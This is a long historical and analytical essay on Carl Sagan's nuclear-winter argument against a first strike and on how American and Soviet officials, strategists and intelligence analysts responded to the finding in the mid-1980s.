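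Nobody designed nuclear winter or chose what would trigger it. It would follow any war that burned enough cities, including one that began by accident, and smoke from a defender's weapons would have the same effect as smoke from an aggressor's. Kahn listed six qualities of a good deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. Nuclear winter is frightening, and it was cheap in the sense that the United States and the Soviet Union had already paid for the warheads. But nobody could control it, and the two countries had, as Sagan put it, spread its triggers all over the Northern Hemisphere.

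Nuclear winter was also not obviously persuasive as a deterrent. A Doomsday Machine deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government that built one could announce it and perhaps demonstrate some of its parts, but governments could learn about nuclear winter only from scientists with computer models.

### Would a strike on silos burn enough?

Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads assumed roughly the mix of yields then in the arsenals, and he warned that it might be somewhat too low for the large ground bursts that destroy silos. His separate estimate for those was 2,000 to 3,000 explosions. The smallest disarming strike, at 2,200 warheads, falls near the bottom of that range, so it is unclear whether it would cause a catastrophe.

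The higher figure also relied largely on dust, the part of the TTAPS findings that has held up least well. The argument therefore depends mostly on smoke from burning cities. Levi and Rothman wrote in *Nuclear winter* (*Physics Today*, 1985) that soot from urban fires would cause the major climatic effects. The international assessment published in 1986 by SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, concluded that the effects of smoke depended more on how many weapons exploded over cities and industrial centres than on any other assumption about the war.

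Many American silos were surrounded by farmland and brush, as Sagan acknowledged, so attacking them alone might produce little smoke. But a disarming strike also has to hit bomber bases, ports and command posts, many of which are close to cities, especially in Europe. SCOPE judged that there were enough such targets for even a fairly limited attack on military forces to cause large fires. An attacker could spare these targets to protect itself from the smoke, but the victim could then retaliate, because it would still have its bombers, its submarines in port and the people who give the orders. This is probably the best defence of Sagan's argument.

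Researchers still dispute whether the fires near those bases would produce enough soot, for the same reasons that the fire modellers at Los Alamos and their critics disagree. A cautious attacker might also choose to strike in December, since a winter war would probably cool the land less than a summer one. That would help only if rain washed most of the smoke out before the next growing season, but soot that reached the stratosphere would still be there in July.

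### Is there a threshold?

Sagan called his threshold crude but relied on it heavily. If Thompson and Schneider were right that there is no sharp threshold, the harm rises more gradually with the amount of smoke and also depends on how much food people can grow and store.

A first strike could be self-defeating even without a sharp threshold for climatic catastrophe. A strike large enough to disarm the enemy would only have to do unacceptable harm to the attacker, and a lost harvest might be enough. The threshold matters more to two other parts of Sagan's case. He argued that arsenals below a certain size could not cause a climatic catastrophe, and he asked whether a government could fight a limited war just below the threshold. Some later studies found that even 100 small weapons might cause years of poor harvests. If so, neither the smaller arsenals nor the limited war would be clearly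 safe.

Because the figure was uncertain, Sagan argued that governments should assume one below the low end of his range, meaning fewer than 500 warheads. That is a reasonable rule for deciding how many weapons to keep, but a reckless leader considering a first strike might assume the high end.

### Must leaders believe the models?

Sagan wrote in 1983 that scientists did not seem to disagree significantly about the conclusions of nuclear winter research, and he expected political leaders to hear about them. He therefore thought a first strike had become much less rational, and perhaps much less likely. Within a year, Teller and Singer were disputing the conclusions in *Nature*. In December 1984, the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* judged that senior Soviet leaders knew of the research but that the evidence was not yet convincing.

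Even a leader who doubts the models might be deterred by a moderate chance of ruin. Suppose he sees one chance in three that they are right. If he is 90 per cent sure that his strike would prevent retaliation, then his chance of escaping both retaliation and nuclear winter falls from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. If he is only 10 per cent sure, it falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, but he already had good reason not to attack. So the climate argument would make the most difference to a leader who felt confident of disarming the enemy. There may have been no such leader in 1983, since both sides had submarines that nobody could reliably find.

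The risk of nuclear winter would matter much less to a leader who thought his country was about to be attacked. He would expect cities to burn whether or not he fired first, so he might still fire first, hoping to limit the damage. Kahn warned that if both sides' forces were vulnerable, a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could start a war that neither side wanted. Sagan hoped that knowledge of nuclear winter would calm this fear, since each side would know that the other had a strong reason not to attack. For that to work, each government has to believe the finding and believe that its rival does too.

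Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Winter*, a study of civil defence, predicted that a nuclear winter would harm the Soviet Union more than the United States because the Soviet Union was further north and its farms were less productive. Nitze had defined winning by comparing the two countries after the war. By that definition, an American first strike could "win" even if it destroyed the American harvest, provided that the Soviet Union ended up worse off. Sagan's argument works against those who expect a war to leave their own country better off, but not against those who only want to come out ahead of the enemy.

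### Ways round it

Sagan spent more space on possible escape routes than on the argument itself. He thought each of them would fail, though for different reasons.

A country might attack on a smaller scale and hope that fear of a climatic catastrophe would deter the victim from retaliating. Sagan accepted that a war could destroy 10 or 20 cities, or 100 silos, and remain well below the threshold for such a catastrophe. But such a war could not disarm a superpower. At two warheads per target, 500 warheads would cover 250 targets, fewer than a quarter of those in the United States. The victim would be furious and still heavily armed. It might retaliate at once against a few important cities, or wait some months for the smoke to clear and then retaliate in full.

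Sagan conceded that a strike of this size might destroy all the land-based forces of Britain, France or China, which had far fewer targets. In Europe, however, the targets were so close to cities that the threshold might be lower. British and French missile submarines would still be a deterrent.

Governments also might not be able to keep such a war small. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* describes a dispute among strategists about this. Some thought that almost any use of nuclear weapons could escalate into a global war. Others, such as Albert Wohlstetter, thought that governments might control a nuclear exchange or stop when they saw their own destruction coming. The volume concludes that "this argument cannot be settled".

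An American strategist, whom Sagan did not name, had proposed banning warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons and having both sides promise not to aim at cities. Lower yields would protect the ozone layer but would not reduce the smoke. Either side could break the promise by changing its missiles' target coordinates soon after inspectors had checked them. Sagan still saw some merit in a symbolic treaty if both sides recognised that burning cities was against their interests.

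Small burrowing warheads were the most serious of the possible ways to strike first without causing a nuclear winter, because they might work. Engineers were developing missiles that could land within about 35 or 40 metres of a target, and warheads that could bury themselves before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres underground digs a crater about 60 metres across, so a warhead of one to ten kilotons could destroy even a very strong silo. It would start few fires and raise little dust. Sagan thought that several thousand of these warheads might explode without causing a nuclear winter.

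He objected that such weapons would be ideal for a first strike. A country that built them would seem to be preparing to disarm its enemy without harming itself, and the enemy might respond by building missile defences. Submarines could still retaliate. For many dangerous years, each side would also have enough of the new weapons to frighten the other and enough of the old ones to ruin the climate. Getting rid of most of the large warheads first would be safer, but a government willing to do that would already have agreed to the disarmament Sagan wanted.

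These are good reasons not to build the weapons, but they do not show that a first strike must be suicidal. That claim depended on the warheads of the early 1980s and could stop being true as weapons changed.

People in shelters would have to stay underground for months, perhaps a year, and would need heating, clean air and food. Few families could afford such a shelter, and building them for everyone would be enormously expensive for governments. The survivors would come out to strong ultraviolet light, disease, swarms of insects and ruined farms. Shelters in the warring countries would also not protect people elsewhere.

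The Oak Ridge study gave a more hopeful assessment of food supplies, finding that both superpowers always held at least a year's reserve. Sagan thought enough American grain stores might survive to feed the population for more than a year, so the two differed little on quantity. Both identified distribution as the difficulty. American cities held about a week's supply of food, and people would have to bring in the rest through cold, darkness and fallout on whatever roads and railways remained.

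Even optimists about missile defence expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking warheads to get through, and Sagan wrote that most competent estimates were between 50 and 99 per cent. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads. If they fired all of them and only 5 per cent got through, 900 would explode on their targets, which is within the threshold range for nuclear winter. If 30 per cent got through, 5,400 would explode. The enemy could also build more warheads to make up for those it expected to lose.

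Sagan added that the only defences then available would intercept warheads close to the ground. An attacker could set the warheads to explode when hit, so a successful interception might start fires in nearby cities or forests and add to the smoke. The Reagan administration nevertheless used nuclear winter as an argument for SDI.

Sagan also mentioned more desperate possibilities. A government might move its missiles into cities and forests so that nobody could attack them without causing a catastrophe, or a country with a small arsenal might build up to the threshold to join the great powers. He expected governments to reject such ideas as too dangerous.

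### The case for deep cuts

Sagan thought none of these measures was adequate, so he concluded that the superpowers should reduce their arsenals until they could no longer cause the catastrophe. He asked for a cut of more than 90 per cent, because cutting 18,000 strategic warheads by 90 per cent would leave 1,800, still within the threshold range. Getting below 500 would take a cut of about 97 per cent. The diplomat George Kennan had already proposed cutting the arsenals by half at first and eventually by more than 84 per cent, and many people thought even the first step was too ambitious.

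Sagan argued that deterrence works only on people who are making a choice. A nuclear war might begin with a computer fault, an unauthorised launch or a leader who had lost his mind, and knowledge of nuclear winter would prevent none of these. While arsenals remained above the threshold for nuclear winter, everyone's safety depended on every future leader and machine in every nuclear country, even in countries with no part in the conflict. Sagan named India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as places that could collapse without being bombed.

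He thought the superpowers could still deter each other with smaller arsenals. Governments in the 1950s and 1960s had described roughly a thousand warheads as enough to destroy either country beyond recovery. By his count, the United States passed the threshold in about 1953 and the Soviet Union in about 1966.

Sagan noticed that the cuts in this proposal could remove the climate risk that had made a first strike self-defeating. If each side had only 200 land targets, an attacker could aim two warheads at each, and a strike with those 400 warheads might disarm the victim's land forces without ruining the climate. Sagan expected this to make governments reluctant to disarm. He therefore relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack at low numbers, and argued that both sides should keep a force that no first strike could destroy. He even suggested that they might help each other build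 one.

That seems right, because anyone who fears a climatic catastrophe should prefer a world where it cannot happen to one where the fear of it usually prevents war. But it means that Sagan offered the idea of a self-defeating first strike as a description of the danger in 1983, not as a plan for keeping the peace.

The superpowers did not follow Sagan's timetable for deep cuts, which he calculated could bring the world below the threshold by 2000. He calculated that a slower plan then before Congress, if continued indefinitely, would do so by about 2020. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) gives a world total of about 13,000 warheads of all kinds, down from a peak of about 70,000. That cut of more than 80 per cent still leaves several times as many warheads as the upper end of Sagan's range.

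### What the strategists made of it

Romero (1984) wrote *Nuclear winter* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military. He asked how military planners would adapt if their leaders took the TTAPS findings seriously, and did not examine whether the findings were correct. He thought planners would stop assigning cities as targets to their reserve forces, and would make each phase of a war much smaller so that the war lasted longer. Later they might move their missiles to places where an attack would cause more smoke, or find ways to defeat an enemy who had done so. In the long run, burrowing warheads might let them fight without causing a nuclear winter.

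On this view, nuclear winter is one more constraint on a war plan, like fuel or range. Romero pointed out that many of these changes were already under way for other reasons, such as better accuracy. He was probably right about the technology, but the wars he described would be hard to manage. In a small, slow nuclear war, commanders would still have to find worthwhile targets, communicate and hold back after weeks of fighting. Several senior American officers had already doubted that this was possible.

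In their 1991 *World Politics* article, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil reviewed the whole debate and found that most people had used the science to support what they already believed. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons that would do less environmental damage, and strategic defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or relying on mutual assured destruction. A smaller group in the centre was more flexible. Rueter and Kalil also listed several notable recent books on nuclear strategy that did not discuss nuclear winter at all, including Weinberger's Pentagon memoir.

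This finding suggests that the science did not settle the argument, though it may still have influenced it. Both camps could accept that a huge attack on or near cities would be a disaster for the attacker. They disagreed about whether to prevent that disaster by making nuclear war cleaner or by making it impossible, and the smoke calculations could not resolve that disagreement.

### Does the threat also bind the victim?

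The harshest reply to Sagan was that nuclear winter might weaken deterrence. A country that fears the smoke from an attack should also fear the smoke from its own retaliation. An enemy that knows this may expect no retaliation and feel freer to attack.

Scouras and colleagues argue that this happens only when one side takes nuclear winter more seriously than the other. Each side then has an interest in not worrying about nuclear winter while its rival does. They think this is a largely unspoken reason American strategists have ignored the subject, though they admit that the size of the effect is highly uncertain.

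The effect also depends on how much smoke the first strike produced. Suppose a Soviet attack has destroyed the American silos and filled the sky with smoke. More smoke would make the darkness last longer but add much less harm than the first smoke did, so an American president would have little climatic reason to hold back. If the attack produced little smoke, the American reply might itself cause the catastrophe, and the president would have a strong reason to hesitate. So the objection is most serious for the limited or very clean attacks that Sagan listed as escape routes.

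Even then, the president could retaliate on a limited scale. Sagan estimated that a country could destroy 10 or 20 enemy cities and stay well below the threshold for nuclear winter. Few governments would accept that loss in exchange for destroying a hundred silos. Later studies of smaller wars make such retaliation look riskier for the country that carries it out, but an attacker would still be foolish to assume it wouldn't happen.

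The problem was worse for the American promise to defend Western Europe, which might require the United States to use nuclear weapons first. If a large first strike is suicidal, it is suicidal for a defender who escalates as well as for an aggressor. In another RAND paper, *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) saw this as a further reason for the European allies to doubt the American commitment. He thought the United States might need to rely more on advanced conventional weapons and on enhanced-radiation warheads (neutron bombs), which kill with radiation and cause less blast and fire. He also stressed that both superpowers had to take the danger seriously.

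Weiner proposed a different solution in his 1984 column. Small battlefield weapons would not come near the threshold, so NATO could credibly threaten to use them against an invading army. He reasoned that neither side would dare go further, so the risk of rapid escalation to all-out war "virtually disappears".

Scouras and colleagues argue that a large war should become less likely if both sides fear nuclear winter and both know it. But they warn that leaders may then feel safer starting a small war, because they trust this fear to keep it small. Contrary to Weiner, Gertler had thought that nuclear winter would abolish the distinction between small "tactical" or "theater" weapons and other nuclear weapons.

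## How Reagan's and Gorbachev's governments received the finding

Both governments publicly accepted that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, and each used the idea to argue for a policy it already had. Reagan and his officials cited it to support missile defence, while Soviet officials cited it to support cutting the American arsenal and denied that any defence could work. Neither side's military seems to have changed its plans because of it.

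### Reagan's interview

Reporters from the *New York Times* interviewed Reagan in the Oval Office on 11 February 1985. The interview covered the Philippines, Nicaragua, Poland and the Middle East, and Reagan mentioned nuclear winter only near the end, when answering a question about SDI (Reagan Library, 1985).

The reporters had already asked Reagan whether he would give up SDI if the Soviets agreed to the deep cuts in offensive weapons that he had proposed. He said he would not, and that the research would continue whatever the arms talks produced. If it led to a workable defence, he said, he would negotiate before deploying it so that the Soviets would not see it as part of an American first strike.

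When asked later why he thought defence would beat offence this time, Reagan compared the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the gas mask. Governments had outlawed poison gas in 1925, but armies had kept their masks in case somebody cheated. He wanted to keep a missile defence after nuclear weapons were gone for the same reason. He also wanted "mutual assured security" in place of mutual assured destruction.

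A reporter then asked whether this defence would protect only the missiles or the whole population. Reagan wanted one that would stop all the attacking missiles, or at least the bulk of them, wherever they were going. He said that even an attack on missile sites would kill any number of people, and that reputable scientists were warning that such a war "could just end up in no victory for anyone". He recalled that a volcano in the 1800s had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. He mentioned "the nuclear winter that scientists have been talking about" and added, "It's possible."

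This is a fairly coherent argument for the wider kind of defence. Defending silos was usually meant to ensure that some missiles survived to retaliate. That might deter an attack, but if deterrence failed, it would do little about the smoke from everything else that burned. The argument's weak point is the phrase about the bulk of the missiles. Sagan calculated that 5 per cent of the two strategic arsenals was enough to reach the threshold range, so a defence that stopped most of the warheads could still fail to prevent a nuclear winter unless the arsenals had also shrunk a great deal. Reagan hoped for such reductions too, and said his goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons.

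The interview shows that Reagan knew of the research and took it seriously enough to bring it up himself, but not that it changed his mind. He had announced SDI seven months before the TTAPS group presented its results, and he had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war. Earlier in the same interview, he still attributed Soviet restraint to the balance of forces rather than to what the smoke would do to them, saying the Soviets did not have enough of a military margin "to tempt them into a first strike".

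According to a National Security Archive headline, Reagan said nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". His actual words were a little less guarded.

### Weinberger's report to Congress

The research had surprised the Pentagon. Burr (2024), in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, quotes Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons, who thought the Defense Department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having overlooked smoke. In a briefing prepared in February 1984, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, warned of "atmospheric trauma". Congress then ordered Weinberger to review the science and explain what it meant for strategy, arms control and civil defence.

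Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted the basic mechanism. He wrote that there was fairly general agreement that fires could lift smoke high enough to spread and cool the ground, but he did not accept that anyone could say how much cooling would follow. A Pentagon advisory panel had told him that the evidence could not rule out either months of freezing or no long-term climatic effects.

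His best technical evidence came from R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, who had studied wildfires around 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. For each target, they worked out the weather, vegetation and likely spread of fire month by month. They found less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This seriously weakened one part of the TTAPS estimate, but cities and suburbs had produced about 130 million of the 225 million tonnes of smoke in the baseline war. Even without wildfires, the total was above the 100 million tonnes that Sagan took as his rough threshold.

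Weinberger concluded that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the case for what the United States was already doing to prevent nuclear war through deterrence, arms reductions and SDI.

Weinberger also wrote that some people were in effect arguing that the United States could relax, because fear of nuclear winter would deter Soviet leaders from attacking. He replied that nobody could be confident that the Soviets expected such effects from every attack the United States might need to deter, or know how that belief would influence them in a crisis. This is the strongest part of his report, because a self-defeating first strike deters only an attacker who believes it is self-defeating, and Weinberger had no way of checking whether Soviet leaders believed that.

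Weinberger is less convincing on arms reductions. The United States was proposing a limit of 5,000 ballistic-missile warheads on each side, a cut of about a third. He admitted that cuts achievable in the near term would probably do little to reduce the consequences of a large war. That is hard to dispute, since the proposal would have left the two sides with a combined 10,000 of these warheads, five times the upper end of Sagan's threshold range. Sagan saw this as a reason for much deeper cuts. Weinberger argued for defences instead, because he thought that even a single layer might protect the atmosphere more than any reduction the Soviets were likely to accept soon.

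This compared a defence that did not exist with cuts that nobody had agreed to. Critics said the Soviets would build more missiles to get through the defence. Weinberger answered that they had increased their weapons fourfold since 1972, when the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so leaving America undefended had not restrained them. He had a point about the 1970s, but the Soviets might have built even more weapons against a defended America.

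Weinberger also listed changes already under way. Over about 20 years the United States had reduced the number of its weapons by some 30 per cent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four, because more accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. It was retiring the large Titan missile. American strategy did not target population as such, he wrote, and included options for keeping a war limited. Smaller warheads would have reduced the dust, but they would have reduced the smoke only if fewer of them exploded near anything that could burn. A strike on an air base at the edge of a city would start fires even if the planners did not mean to hit the city.

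He said it was too early to design new measures against climatic effects, and the agency responsible for civil defence said the same about its own plans. Both treated the uncertainty of the science as a reason not to change anything, but Weinberger still cited the possible effects in favour of SDI.

### Opposite conclusions from the same science

Retro Report's documentary about nuclear winter includes two clips from NBC's news of 2 March 1985. In one, the newsreader announces that the Pentagon has accepted the theory as valid. In the other, Timothy Wirth, a Democratic congressman from Colorado, says the theory implies that the United States should build fewer weapons, not more. Wirth and Weinberger agreed that a nuclear winter was possible but disagreed sharply about what to do about it.

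People who doubted the science also disagreed about weapons policy. Teller was promoting SDI in these years and, according to Burr, looked for ways to refute or weaken the TTAPS findings, whereas Weinberger, another prominent supporter of SDI, used the theory. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology favoured arms control but was deeply critical of TTAPS and thought its authors had published too early.

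### The consultants

The Defense Nuclear Agency had also paid a private firm, Palomar Corporation, to spend a year studying what nuclear winter would mean for policy. Palomar delivered its 73-page report in the summer of 1985, and the Los Angeles Times obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. The newspaper's article, *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, described conclusions much less reassuring than Weinberger's.

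Some of the consultants' conclusions supported Sagan. They thought the risk of a nuclear winter might make leaders less willing to strike first, since the long-term damage could outweigh the military gain. In a crisis, the Soviet Union might find it hard to threaten a strike with its ten-warhead SS-18 missiles, since neither government would expect it to risk the climatic damage. The same reasoning counted against the American MX missile, which also carried ten warheads, and favoured smaller missiles with one low-yield warhead each.

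But the consultants also found that nuclear winter might make one form of first strike more attractive. A "decapitating attack" on the enemy's leaders and command centres needs far fewer warheads than the thousands required to attack its missile forces, so it would raise less smoke. A government that feared nuclear winter might therefore try to prevent the enemy from ordering a launch instead of trying to destroy its missiles.

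Sagan's argument does not rule this out, because it depends on the number of warheads needed for a disarming strike. The attack would still be extremely risky, because command centres are often in or near large cities, which would burn, and a surviving submarine captain might have authority to fire. But the possibility is worrying because it would give both governments a reason to prepare to launch sooner. The consultants suggested that the United States might need better-protected command centres.

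The consultants also doubted the value of limited nuclear options, the plans for small strikes that Weinberger counted among the ways of reducing climatic damage. If such a strike could cause a severe nuclear winter, they wrote, it might threaten the survival of the United States even if no weapon exploded on American soil, so an American threat to carry it out would be hard to believe. If only a very large war could cause a nuclear winter, they thought it might matter little for planning, because the immediate destruction would be so great.

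They thought SDI would prevent some fires by shooting down warheads, but that smoke and dust might blind the optical sensors it relied on. They also thought that if the country under attack retaliated on a massive scale, its own weapons could cause a nuclear winter, a possibility Weinberger's report had left out. A shield over the United States would not stop American warheads from hitting Soviet cities, and the smoke from those fires would drift back.

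The consultants warned that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily help them survive for long, because existing civil defence plans provided for days or weeks, not months. The Pentagon said the study did not represent official policy.

### The auditors

Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's report and ordered another by March 1986. That month the General Accounting Office (1986), the auditing arm of Congress, published *Nuclear Winter*, a review based on the scientific literature and interviews with people inside and outside the government. The auditors found the theory plausible but full of uncertainties, and did not recommend a policy.

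The many Pentagon and armed-forces officials interviewed all knew about nuclear winter, but none planned or contemplated any action. An official on the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs said that planners counted only the immediate blast damage when judging the consequences of an attack on a target. They therefore left out fire and the smoke it would produce. Palomar's consultants had found the same gap in detailed attack planning. It is difficult to see how planners could have adjusted the options in Weinberger's report to reduce the danger to the climate when they did not estimate how much a target would burn.

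The people the auditors consulted disagreed over policy. Some wanted massive cuts in nuclear arsenals, while others thought smaller arsenals would make nuclear war seem safer to fight. Some expected a new race to build weapons that caused less fire. Another worry was that if scientists later lowered their estimates of the climate effects, nuclear war would seem more thinkable than before. This worry became relevant within months, when Thompson and Schneider published their milder results.

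The White House science office objected to any discussion of policy in the auditors' report, saying it gave the theory more validity than it deserved, and suggested that they change the report's tenor. The auditors refused. The office argued that researchers should settle the basic science first, but this was less persuasive because the defense secretary had published his own discussion of policy a year earlier, in which he cited the finding as a point in favour of SDI.

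Research money was also short. An interagency committee had considered spending $50 million over five years, according to Burr, but the agencies cut this to a few million dollars of new money and promised nothing for later years. In 1988, well after the public argument had died down, another federal committee sponsored a review of SCOPE's work on farming and food after a nuclear war. The reviewers found that SCOPE had, if anything, understated the devastation.

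### How the research reached Soviet leaders

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the main link between the Soviet researchers and the leadership. He chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which Academy members set up in spring 1983, soon after Reagan announced SDI, to campaign against the nuclear arms race. Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, was another leading member. Both men advised Gorbachev on SDI after he took power.

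The most detailed account of the Soviet research is an American report, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, which the CIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency and the Department of Energy's intelligence staff prepared together in December 1984. The agencies relied mostly on scientists and diplomats who had met the Soviet researchers, and on a Soviet scientist who had recently defected.

In the analysts' account, Alexandrov was a mathematician whose superiors moved him from gas dynamics to climatology in 1976. He visited the United States in 1978, 1980 and 1982 and obtained two American climate models. Velikhov probably assigned him to nuclear winter in 1983. The Soviets seem to have picked up the basic figures that April, at the meeting where scientists reviewed the TTAPS work, and by August they had finished a paper to present at a conference in Italy. The analysts thought such a project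 would normally have taken years in the Soviet Union. One run of the simulation took 40 hours on the computer in Moscow and would have taken about eight minutes on an American Cray-1.

Alexandrov's team printed the paper in English, which suggests they wrote it mainly for foreigners. But Velikhov said he had also personally briefed Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov, and Chief of the General Staff Nikolai Ogarkov. The CIA and its partners believed such briefings had taken place, though they had not noticed any significant interest from the Soviet military.

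None of the three still held the same post when Gorbachev went to Geneva. Ogarkov lost his in September 1984, Ustinov died that December, and Eduard Shevardnadze replaced Gromyko as foreign minister in July 1985. So even if Velikhov described his briefings accurately, they are evidence more about the old leadership than about the one that negotiated with Reagan. Velikhov also had an interest in appearing to have influence with powerful people.

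### Gorbachev at Chequers

Better evidence about Gorbachev himself comes from his visit to Britain in December 1984, three months before he became Soviet leader. He met the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, at Chequers, her official country house, on 16 December. 10 Downing Street's *Meeting with Mr Gorbachev* (1984) contains the British record of their afternoon talk. The government released it only in 2014, according to an archive entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union*.

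Gorbachev told Thatcher he wanted to show her a full-page diagram that his advisers had found in the *New York Times* of 22 February 1984. It compared the three million tonnes of explosives used in the Second World War with the 15 billion tonnes of explosive power that the superpowers now had. Gorbachev said that a fraction of this would be enough to cause a nuclear winter, and that he therefore agreed with Thatcher that there were far more nuclear weapons than necessary.

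The comparison comes to 5,000 Second World Wars. The smallest war TTAPS studied, an attack on 100 city centres, would use less than 1 per cent of that total, so Gorbachev reported the research correctly.

Thatcher was not sure how relevant nuclear winter was beside "the destruction, incineration and death which would precede it". She said nuclear weapons were there to deter war and could do so at a much lower level. Her objection is a common one, and there are at least two answers to it. Most countries would escape the incineration but not the cold, and so would an attacker who prevented retaliation. Gorbachev gave neither answer and moved on to the danger of accidents, citing a Russian proverb that once a year even an unloaded gun can go off.

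The record shows that Gorbachev knew of nuclear winter while he was still one of several Politburo members, and thought it worth raising with a foreign leader. It also shows that he used it to argue that the arsenals were absurdly large, without arguing that a first strike would destroy the attacker.

This does not prove what Gorbachev believed. He was hoping to influence a close ally of Reagan's, and he spent much of the afternoon attacking American plans for weapons in space. A diagram from an American newspaper was a clever choice because Thatcher could hardly call it Soviet propaganda. Still, it is interesting that his advisers had given him this and not a Soviet study.

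### The charge of propaganda

The American intelligence assessment used information up to 10 December 1984, six days before the talk at Chequers. The analysts knew what Soviet leaders said in public about nuclear winter, but wrote that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were "not known". The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, reproduces the passage.

They were much more confident that Moscow was running a propaganda campaign. They thought it first targeted scientists abroad, who would persuade the Western public and eventually Western governments that the American arsenal was too large. Soviet speakers at international meetings also stressed that no defence against a nuclear attack would work. The campaign had some success; for example, Alexandrov testified before the US Congress.

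The CIA and its partners had reasonable evidence for this. Soviet scientists publicly said that a nuclear winter was certain and severe, but privately admitted to large uncertainties and to errors that exaggerated the cooling. They claimed that a war of only 100 to 150 megatons could cause one, yet in joint work with Western scientists they urged their colleagues to model wars of about 20,000 megatons, four times the TTAPS baseline. Weinberger added that they had repeatedly ignored an American request for data from old Soviet nuclear tests and large fires, which might have reduced the uncertainty. He wrote that it was hard to tell Soviet scientists from propagandists on this subject.

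All this supports the charge that Soviet officials exploited the finding. It is weaker evidence of whether they believed it, since a government can publicise a danger for selfish reasons and still think the danger is real. Weinberger went further than the evidence when he wrote that the Soviets showed no sign of seeing nuclear winter as more than an opportunity for propaganda. The intelligence analysts, who were more careful, thought Soviet leaders probably expected a nuclear war to bring some cold and darkness, but not to end life on Earth. They also believed Soviet military planners would want to know how much their own strikes, and the American reply, would harm the Soviet Union. The prevailing winds would probably carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than they carried Soviet smoke to America.

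The analysts expected little to come of such worries. Soviet strategy relied on striking first if war seemed certain, and on using large numbers of weapons. Officials would therefore demand very strong proof before accepting that this strategy might ruin their own country, and the scientists probably could not provide it. One sign that officials had changed their minds would be an increase in food reserves to about a year's supply for the population.

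The CIA and its partners also explained Sagan's argument that a first strike would be self-defeating more clearly than any Soviet spokesman they quoted, and saw that it could weaken NATO's nuclear threats too. They added that not all scientists agreed there was a climatic threshold. Soviet scientists showed little interest in the threshold, except to say that it was very low. The claim that any nuclear war would kill everyone was more useful for a campaign against nuclear weapons in general.

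Each government's inaction also gave the other a reason not to act. The analysts said Moscow would not change its forces because the science was not yet convincing and because Soviet leaders saw no response to it in American programmes. Weinberger would not count on nuclear winter to deter the Soviets, partly because he saw no sign that it had affected their strategy.

Congress recommended that Reagan propose a joint study to the Soviet Union during arms talks, with an exchange of data and findings. This might have helped, but the CIA and its partners had thought the Soviet government unlikely to agree to joint research, because its official position was that scientists had already proved the theory.

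Soviet diplomacy under Gorbachev concentrated on SDI. Shevardnadze gave his first speech to the United Nations on 24 September 1985, two months before the Geneva summit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Proposes a World 'Star Peace' Program*, he called for a plan under which all nations would share the benefits of space research and keep weapons out of space. The name "Star Peace" was a response to "Star Wars", the popular name for SDI. Shevardnadze was trying to stop SDI, which Reagan had defended that February by citing nuclear winter.

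### The Moscow Trust Group

Soviet citizens who wanted to discuss nuclear war outside official channels took a considerable risk. In June 1982 a few Muscovites founded the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, usually called the Moscow Trust Group. They held both governments responsible for the arms race, while the official Soviet peace movement blamed only the West. They also wanted ordinary Americans and Russians to meet and talk.

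Members of the group also raised the subject of nuclear winter, and the authorities punished them even though *Izvestia*, the government newspaper, was publishing articles about it. They had put Sergei Batovrin, an artist who helped to found the group, in a psychiatric hospital in 1982. In August 1985, five months after Gorbachev came to power, a Moscow court sentenced another member, the doctor Vladimir Brodsky, to three years in a labour camp for "hooliganism".

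That autumn, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its Soviet co-president, the cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov, was a senior health official. Batovrin, by then in exile, argued in the *New York Times* that Soviet dissidents deserved the prize.

The state was probably punishing these people for organising independently, not for their views on smoke. Even so, their treatment supports the American charge of propaganda, because it suggests that officials wanted the finding to alarm foreigners but did not want Soviet citizens to draw conclusions from it. It also limits the ways the research could have influenced Soviet policy. In the United States, Wirth could go on television and demand fewer weapons, and Congress could order the defense secretary to explain himself, but in Moscow any influence had to come through people like Velikhov, who already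 had access to the leadership.

American scientists met some resistance too. Pollack and Brian Toon, another TTAPS author, worked for NASA, and Burr writes that they faced institutional pressure not to present their results. They presented them anyway, and neither was imprisoned for it.

### Gorbachev in 2000

Gorbachev gave his own account in September 2000, almost nine years after he lost power, in a Salon interview titled *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*. At the time he headed Green Cross International, an environmental organisation. The interviewer recalled his steps against the arms race and asked whether the environment now needed something equally daring.

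Gorbachev said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality", to act.

It is the most direct statement from either leader that the research influenced him. The Chequers record gives the statement some support, because it shows that Gorbachev was talking about nuclear winter before he came to power, and not only after he retired and became an environmental campaigner.

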